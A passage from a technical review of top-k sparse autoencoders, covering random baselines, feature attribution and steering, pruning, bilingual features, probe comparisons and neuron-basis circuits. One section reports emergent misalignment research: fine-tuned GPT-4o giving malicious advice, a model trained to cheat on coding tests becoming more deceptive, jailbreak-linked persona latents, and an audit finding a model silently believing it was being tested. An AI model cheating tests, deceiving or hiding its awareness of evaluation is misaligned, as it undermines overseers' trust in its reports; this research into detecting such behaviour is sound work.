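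Combining training runs may reduce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new dictionary from those that recurred most. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary top-k autoencoder, stayed competitive on *SAEBench*, and had fewer unstable latents. The method multiplies the compute needed for training, and it selects for directions that these autoencoders tend to find, which need not be the ones the language model uses.

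### Freezing parts of the autoencoder at random

Korznikov's group asked how much an autoencoder's scores depend on what it has learned. Their partly random autoencoders, which came close to trained ones on probing, were of three kinds:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder and biases.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, so chance largely determines what each latent responds to. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.
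- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

The main experiments covered BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, trained on 500 million tokens. Plain top-k showed the same pattern in a smaller test on one Gemma layer. The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents and an average of 160 active. Probing uses the single best latent for each task, and RAVEL is the fact-editing test from *SAEBench*.

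| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen baseline also came close to the fully trained autoencoder, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

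Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These baseline scores come from the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on all three. The frozen decoder did best on probing but poorly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on editing but had a larger gap on probing.

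### What a small gap means

The experiment is strong evidence that a good score does not prove an autoencoder has found the model's features. Even a frozen encoder reaches 64% in probing, where guessing gives 50%. Random directions can still respond to real information because the language model's activation vectors are already structured.

This comparison is weaker evidence that trained latents are no better than random ones, because two of the three baselines learn a great deal. With a frozen decoder, training still determines when each latent activates, and probing and automated explanations measure those activations. The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, so its cosine with a real feature can reach about 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions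 typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Some gaps are also small because the test barely distinguishes the versions. On layer 19 of Gemma, every BatchTopK version had a RAVEL score between 0.49 and 0.51, although probing with five latents there separated the fully trained version (0.90) from the best baseline (0.83) fairly clearly. In 30 comparisons per measure, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on single-latent probing and 20 on editing. Each comparison had only three seeds per version, so a non-significant difference could still be real.

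Training length may also matter. Korznikov's group found that after 5% of training, a JumpReLU autoencoder's decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86. This could partly explain why seeds matter so much, since latents that stay near different starting points will differ. But the run used only 500 million tokens, which is short for 73,728 latents by the standards of Gao's group, and longer training might widen the gap between the autoencoder and the baselines.

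Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders, and recommend that new designs report the same baselines. Comparing autoencoders retrained with different seeds can reveal differences that the usual scores miss. When Gerasimov's group trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automated explanations could still score highly, but the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply. The latents that recur with the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on what the language model has learned.

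Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied this control to the effects of latents rather than their directions, using L1-penalised autoencoders on two image models. Li removed a latent, separately removed its match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the image model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the image model, layer and width. None passed when the second dictionary had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Li did not test top-k autoencoders or language models. A low pass rate for them would be more serious than a low cosine similarity, because matched latents would then affect the model differently.

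## What top-k features have been used for

Many applications of top-k autoencoders start from a language model's behaviour. Researchers look for latents connected to that behaviour, work out what the latents respond to, and then edit them.

### Finding a latent and changing it

The search starts with a behaviour expressed as a number m, such as the logit of a swear word minus the logit of a milder word. The researcher runs the model on a text, encodes the activation vectors, and gives each latent a score:

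    attribution = zᵢ × ∂m/∂zᵢ

A latent's gradient is how much m would rise per unit of extra activation. It equals the inner product of the latent's decoder direction with the gradient of m at the activation vector, so one backward pass is enough to score every latent. Multiplying the latent's gradient by its activation estimates how far m would fall without the latent. A latent with activation 4 and gradient 0.5 scores 2, while a more active one with activation 10 and gradient 0.05 scores 0.5.

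This assumes the effect is proportional to the activation, which is often wrong for large changes, so the scores only provide a shortlist. The top-k rule keeps the list short because all but k latents score zero on each token. The researcher then reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly, along with a random sample of the other texts that activate it.

The last step is to set the latent to a chosen value c and see what the model writes:

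    x′ = x + (c − zᵢ) dᵢ

Setting c to zero removes the latent. Holding c at any fixed value is called clamping. The edit is added to the original activation vector, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error stays in place and any change in the output comes from the edit alone.

Gao and colleagues found a profanity latent in GPT-2 small by ranking latents this way. When they clamped it to negative values, the model swore much less, though it could still copy swear words from the prompt. A latent that has passed through a ReLU is never negative, so this edit does more than remove the latent. It also pushes the activation vector in a direction the autoencoder could not produce with that latent. The experiment shows that the direction influences swearing, but it does not measure how much the latent contributes at its ordinary values.

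### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a top-k autoencoder to look for the cause. They first showed that the effect was not specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make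 money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents with k = 64 and read the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer. It followed the Gao group's recipe, including AuxK, but trained on passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 64 and on 136 billion tokens overall. All of its training data came from the base model, before any instruction tuning. The group expected the representations behind this generalisation to form during pretraining, and applied the same autoencoder to every later version of the model.

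Wang's group then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, which is known as model diffing:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and average each latent's activation over all tokens except the system message.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose, using the mean rise over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each candidate by adding a multiple of its decoder direction at every token. Keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
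4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, and use the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent. Keep the ten most effective latents.

The procedure ranks latents by how much they changed instead of by activation times gradient, but the later steps are the same. The steering test mattered because the size of a latent's rise poorly predicted its effect. The most effective latent ranked tenth, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

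### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues called the tenth-ranked latent the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activated on attempts to make the model drop its restrictions, especially those asking it to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separated these prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastically bad advice.

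Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. But the latent doesn't account for everything fine-tuning changed. Steering with it produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, although the misaligned models had been trained on wrong answers. Steering with a satire latent did increase factual errors.

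The group's explanation is that a language model learns many characters during pretraining, some of which are more likely to give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then lower the loss by making such a character more active, which also brings out the rest of its behaviour. In support of this, adding the toxic persona direction to the original model lowered its loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice.

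The rise in this one latent also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the group had chosen the latent using some of the same models. The results on other models are more informative:

- **Small amounts of bad data.** The latent rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the behavioural test still found no misalignment. That test first detected it at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.
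- **Cheating on tests.** A GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the same behavioural test, but the latent was more active than in a comparison model. Other tests found that the cheating model was more deceptive.
- **Human-written data.** Some models became both incoherent and mildly misaligned after training on ordinary human answers. The latent barely rose in them, so it would not have flagged them. The group thinks this is a different phenomenon.

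An auditor usually wouldn't have prompts that already bring out the problem. When the group ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Someone reading the list could have found them, but the group still needed the misalignment prompts to show that these latents affected behaviour. They acknowledge that the case was also easy because the fine-tuning was short and the change in behaviour was obvious.

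Some of the findings did not need an autoencoder. Betley's group had discovered the behaviour by sampling answers. Reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote about adopting a "bad boy" persona. In concurrent work, Soligo and colleagues took the difference between the average activations on aligned and misaligned answers, which gave a direction that could also increase or reduce misalignment. The autoencoder added several separate directions, each with pretraining passages that suggested what it represented. Wang's group say it let them progress faster than simpler methods would have, but they did not measure this.

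### Tracing the persona back to training text

If pretraining creates these personas, the texts that activate their latents should resemble the texts the personas came from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on four open models. The autoencoders for Llama and Qwen used a fixed k of 64 with about 131,000 latents. The two for Gemma came from Google DeepMind's collections, which specify an average L0 instead.

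The researchers compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, so that changes caused by the subject matter would cancel out. Most of the 200 latents whose activations rose most had no apparent connection to alignment. The researchers therefore read the latents' explanations and picked 126 candidates across the four models, of which 25 caused misalignment when steered. The next table compares the misalignment rate from steering the strongest latent for each model with the highest rate from fine-tuning in any field. All steered rates are from settings where at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

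| Model | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers, steered | Misaligned answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

A control on three of the models supports the choice of latents. Steering with 50 random latents from the same top 200 caused coherent misalignment at average rates of 0.2% or less, against 2% to 5% for the selected ones. But the latents that caused the most misalignment were not always good at removing it, and in Qwen and Gemma 2 they did not remove it consistently across fields. Raising latents that fine-tuning had suppressed often worked well. In Llama, raising one such latent, linked to the model's role as an assistant, cut misaligned answers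 after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%.

Vetter and colleagues took 23 of the latents that caused misalignment and ranked a million web documents by each latent's average activation. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top 1,000 documents raised that latent's activation in 21 of the 23 cases.

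Training on the documents selected by a latent did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after a language model had tidied the documents and paired them with suitable prompts. Among the runs with less than 10% incoherent answers, the highest misalignment rate was 0.8%. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these pairs produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8%, and also caused misalignment in a model other than the one whose latent had selected the documents. Similar pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect. On Gemma 3, for instance, the rate was 4.0% instead of 10.4%.

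The content of the documents therefore matters, but so does something about the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style. Language models had also scored the documents for quality and misalignment, so the latents were not the only basis for selecting that content. The evidence for a link to pretraining is weaker still, because the documents came from an open collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data, and a document can strongly activate a latent without having helped to create it. Testing whether such documents did help would require retraining with them added or removed.

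### What pruning does to a model's features

Pruning makes a language model smaller by setting many of its weights to zero. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained top-k autoencoders on three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, before and after pruning. They used k = 64 and eight times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. They counted a latent from the original model as surviving if it and a latent from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

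Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also uses the typical size of each weight's inputs to select weights for removal. With 30% of the weights removed from Gemma 2 2B, 79% of latents survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning. Rare latents survived much more often than common ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with only 15% of the most common fifth.

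The paper suggests that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones, but the training procedure could produce the same pattern. Dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1% to 4% of their latents. The dictionaries for the original and pruned models were both trained with seed 0, so they presumably started from the same random weights. Latents that moved little from their starting weights would then match regardless of pruning, and rare latents move least because they receive the fewest updates.

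The small amount of training data makes this more likely. The autoencoders saw 1.5 million distinct tokens, or roughly 80 to 160 per latent, whereas Koriagin's group needed about 1,250 per latent at their largest budget. One could test the explanation by matching latents across dictionaries trained from different seeds.

Borobia and colleagues also found that removing a surviving latent changed the model's output no more than removing one that had not survived. In Gemma 3, the KL divergences were 0.695 and 0.696. But their procedure inserted the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, not just the edit. The average latent is active on only 0.7% of tokens, so nearly all of the divergence probably comes from reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups.

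Most of the difference between the pruning methods was already visible in perplexity. With 30% of Gemma 2's weights removed, perplexity was 489 for Wanda and 2,359 for magnitude pruning. On Gemma 3, more latents survived Wanda than magnitude pruning (67% against 52%), but perplexity was worse (822 against 333). Latent survival is therefore not simply another measure of how well the model works, and neither is reconstruction error. After Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, an existing autoencoder for the original model still left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, yet the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020.

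### How a bilingual model comes to share features

In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) used top-k autoencoders to study whether a model trained on English and Japanese learns shared concepts from the start, or learns each language separately and connects them later. They trained separate autoencoders on different training stages and layers of five models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents with k = 32 and was trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, half in each language.

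They counted a latent as belonging to one language if more than 90% of its strong activations were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. A mixed latent could represent a shared concept or respond at random, so they also measured how similar its tokens were in meaning:

    monosemanticity = 1 − (entropy over groups of similar tokens) / (entropy over tokens)

Suppose "dog" accounts for 50% of a latent's activations, "cat" for 40% and "hat" for 10%. The score is 0.66 if "dog" and "cat" fall into one group, and 1 if all three do.

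In the middle of the largest model, most latents responded to more than one language during the first 400 million tokens of training, but the tokens each one responded to had little in common. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, latents became specific to one language and more consistent in meaning. One responded to "give", "gave" and "given", and another to Japanese names of countries. After that, mixed-language latents became more common again, but each now responded to tokens with related meanings, such as "assign" and its Japanese equivalent. Mixed-language latents returned most strongly in the middle layers and in larger models.

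Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) sorted 100 latents by hand at each of six stages in the training of a 1.8-billion-parameter model in *How LLMs Learn*, an earlier version of the work. Latents for single tokens became common first, and those for broader concepts increased later. Both versions compare the proportions of different kinds of latent instead of matching individual ones, so their results depend less on the seed than those of the pruning study.

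A study of individual neurons had already found that multilingual understanding grows with training and model size. Inaba and colleagues used autoencoders to describe the intermediate stage in more detail and to test whether shared features help. For the test, they encoded the finished model's activations, kept 5,000 latents of one type, and added a tenth of their decoded output to the same layer of a version trained on only about 40 billion tokens.

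| Latents added | English perplexity | Japanese perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 |
| Mixed | 18.36 | 25.20 |

Mixed latents helped most in both languages, but only by about 2%. Part of every gain may come from the decoder's offset b_pre, which the published formula adds no matter which latents are kept. That would explain why English latents slightly improved predictions in Japanese. The offset can't explain the differences between the groups, but those differences could reflect how often each group's latents are active as well as what they represent.

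### Choosing images to train on

Researchers can also use latents to describe a dataset, without editing the model that produced them. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose a small set of training images that still covers uncommon objects, textures and backgrounds. Its autoencoder takes features from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, as input. The main text cites Makhzani and Frey's work and Gao's but does not specify the sparsity rule, so this may not be a top-k autoencoder.

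For each image, the method records every latent's highest activation on any patch. It then adds images one at a time to increase

    F(S) = Σ over latents c of log(1 + total activation of c in the chosen set S)

The logarithm makes rare latents more valuable. Adding one unit to a latent that has none raises F by 0.69, while adding one to a latent that has 99 raises it by 0.01. A second term favors images that share latents with similar images, which keeps the set from filling with unusual images. A classifier trained on 10% of a collection of bird photographs reached 42.9% accuracy when the photographs were chosen by the full method, 37.9% without the second term, and 33.1% when they were chosen by rarity alone. Random selection gave 35.6%, and the best competing method gave 39.7%.

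One latent responded to human hands and was active on 160 of the 23,929 bird photographs. Random selection kept 20 of them and the new method kept 60, covering 50 species. Accuracy on test images with prominent hands rose from 28.6% to 51.4%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 35 images, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the example shows how a latent can be used to find a gap in the data that nobody had labelled.

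Zhang and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With 10% of the images, it was 68.6% for their method and 52.3% for random selection. Their subset contained far more birds on the "wrong" background (18.8% against 4.0%), and random subsets with the same mix reached 63.7%. Anyone with background labels could therefore get about 70% of the gain by balancing the backgrounds directly, but the latents made this possible without labels. The latents also seem to have picked out more useful images within each group, which would account for the remaining five points.

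However, at the same 10% budget, a competing method was more accurate on photographs of cars (26.0% against 23.9%).

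## Probes, prompts and single neurons as competitors

Wang's group did not measure how much their autoencoder gained over simpler methods, but other researchers have compared autoencoders with such methods on the same tasks. Many of them used JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, so some of the results apply to top-k autoencoders only by inference.

### Detecting a known concept

The standard low-compute detector is a linear probe trained on labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe works better when it reads an autoencoder's latents instead of the model's activations, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* If latents match human concepts, they should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a probe that reads them has fewer irrelevant patterns to fit.

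The group collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. They took the activation vector of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and encoded it with JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope. They then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Five baselines used the original activation vectors: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

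Picking the best of many probes by test score would favour whichever side had more attempts. The group therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best validation score, and only then looks at the test score. They measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the available methods improves this practitioner's test score.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. There was no meaningful average gain with as few as two examples, or when positive examples made up from 5% to 95% of the data. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, one autoencoder probe did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

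Autoencoder probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

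In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes also beat autoencoders on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differ from the training ones. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

Some of the evidence on detection comes from top-k autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with top-k autoencoders from *Llama Scope*. They also compared eight autoencoder designs, including top-k, on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. DeepMind's public autoencoders for Gemma use JumpReLU, so DeepMind's result is probably about that design.

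### Stronger baselines

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, not just its activation on the last token.

When Kantamneni's group tried this on a random subset of their tasks, autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the group added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic had also pooled its baseline, by taking the maximum of each entry of the activation vector across tokens. That is a weak method for the residual stream, where individual entries have no special meaning.

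An autoencoder was also not needed to find apparent labelling errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, but logistic regression had also flagged such sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels.

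On the sentences where the vote differed from the label, however, the single latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. This is probably because the autoencoder learned the latent without CoLA's labels, while the regression was trained to reproduce their errors. An unsupervised detector may therefore be useful when label errors are systematic, even though autoencoders did not help when the errors were random.

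*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which early results for autoencoders looked promising, but the improvements disappeared once the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. It tested two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the automatic labels of JumpReLU latents in Gemma Scope.

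A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

    score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, as with a fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept.

The benchmark also tests how well each method detects text that contains the concept. The table gives averages over the four layers.

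| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting steers the model with a written instruction to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu's group introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. The supervised methods had at most 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate.

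The last two rows suggest that bad labels on its latents caused much of the autoencoder's failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best separated the two classes, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A suitable latent often existed, but choosing latents by their labels missed it.

Better detection did not improve steering, though. The linear probe also had one of the best scores for detection and one of the worst for steering. A direction that detects a concept may not make the model express it.

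Some conditions were unfavourable to autoencoders. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas. On Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoders had been trained on the base model's activations but were used to steer the instruction-tuned version. But every concept came from the autoencoders' own lists, so each should have had a latent if the labels were right.

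AxBench did not test top-k autoencoders. Its steering method would work for them unchanged, because it only adds a latent's decoder direction to the activation vector. Its detection formula would have to change, because it computes one latent on its own, and the top-k rule needs the scores of all the latents. Nothing about the top-k rule suggests that it would close a gap as large as the one between 0.165 and 0.894, but AxBench's results can't confirm this.

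### Choosing better latents for steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated autoencoders. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA. If that reference result is the 0.615 in the table, the score rose almost fourfold but was still well below prompting. AxBench takes its concepts from Gemma Scope, so this result probably concerns JumpReLU too.

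They also found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering. Kantamneni's group had similarly found that autoencoders with a higher L0 made better probes, while width hardly mattered. Both results are reasons not to choose a very small k for a top-k autoencoder just because the codes are easier to read, though neither identifies the best k.

The improvement requires labelled examples, which an autoencoder is supposed to work without. Someone who has examples of a concept could use them to train ReFT-r1 or a LoRA instead. The autoencoder's remaining advantage is that one dictionary covers many concepts.

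*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) uses another unsupervised method, which breaks MLP activations into small groups of neurons that tend to be active together. On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, steering with these groups worked better than steering with autoencoder latents or difference in means.

### Concepts nobody has labelled

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these are the wrong tests. Someone has to think of a concept and collect examples before training a probe, while an autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without either step. Wu and colleagues accept that supervised methods require concepts to be known in advance.

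The best evidence for this reply is OpenAI's persona study, which found latents that nobody had searched for, although the misbehaviour was already known.

Kantamneni and colleagues list three other successes. Researchers used autoencoders to remove a bias from a classifier, to find flaws in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data was scarce. Each is a single case, and some baselines were more rigorous than others.

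Kantamneni's group also tested directly whether sparse autoencoders help with discovery. One latent separated human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops. This led them to a flaw in the dataset, where ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw.

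An autoencoder still has some advantages here. Sites such as Neuronpedia already show what many latents respond to, so the search takes less work. An autoencoder can also separate several patterns that a single probe would combine. The probe in this example needed labels for the two classes, so the test provides little evidence about cases where nobody knows what to compare.

By 2026, other methods could also search without labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of latents with text. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another reconstructs the vector from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the reconstruction error.

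Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The audit revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods, which matters because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description can still be wrong.

### Circuits made of neurons

The strongest challenge to learned dictionaries in 2026 came from neurons, the units they were meant to replace. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of neurons needed to account for a behaviour with the number of autoencoder latents needed.

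The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two logits and kept the top ones as a circuit. They then fixed every other neuron at its average value. If m is the logit difference, then

    faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

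If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron fixed at its average, and 3.6 with only the circuit running normally, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also fixed the circuit's neurons at their averages and left everything else running. The preference should then disappear if the circuit is complete.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and autoencoders trained on MLP outputs needed circuits of similar size. The autoencoders came from *Llama Scope*, so this comparison directly tests top-k autoencoders. The group reports supporting results on Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders.

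Earlier studies found neurons less efficient than autoencoders partly because they used the entries of the MLP block's output vector as "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons inside the block, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders by estimating each neuron's effect with RelP, a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the given input.

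In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions suggested steps such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Hand-picking neurons to fit a known answer is weak evidence, but the researchers also edited the neurons. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

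Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and even a small circuit may be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata made a broader claim in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had co-written *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which found very few interpretable neurons. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

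Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons gradually extending what they respond to. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. The example also shows how much the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

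*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, gives more measurements. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though comparison with random text is a weak test of precision.

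*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on LessWrong, tested 23 models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. As Gemma 3 models got larger, the share of their neurons they needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction would therefore mean examining more neurons in a larger model, whereas a top-k autoencoder lets the user fix the number of active features per token and accept some reconstruction error.

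Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

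In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports using neurons to explain what a model is about to write. It is weaker support for using them as detectors, since the "John" neuron's activity alone doesn't show whether the text is about software or scripture.

Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, fits this pattern. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, similar to OpenAI's use of its autoencoder in the persona study.

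### Why the residual stream is different

These results weaken the case for training a dictionary on MLP activations, as Bricken's group did in 2023. They are less relevant to Gao's autoencoders, which are trained on the residual stream, because neurons exist only inside MLP blocks.

Neurons do offer an indirect way to describe the residual stream, because it is a running sum of what earlier parts of the model wrote:

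    residual vector = token embedding + attention outputs + Σ hⱼ wⱼ

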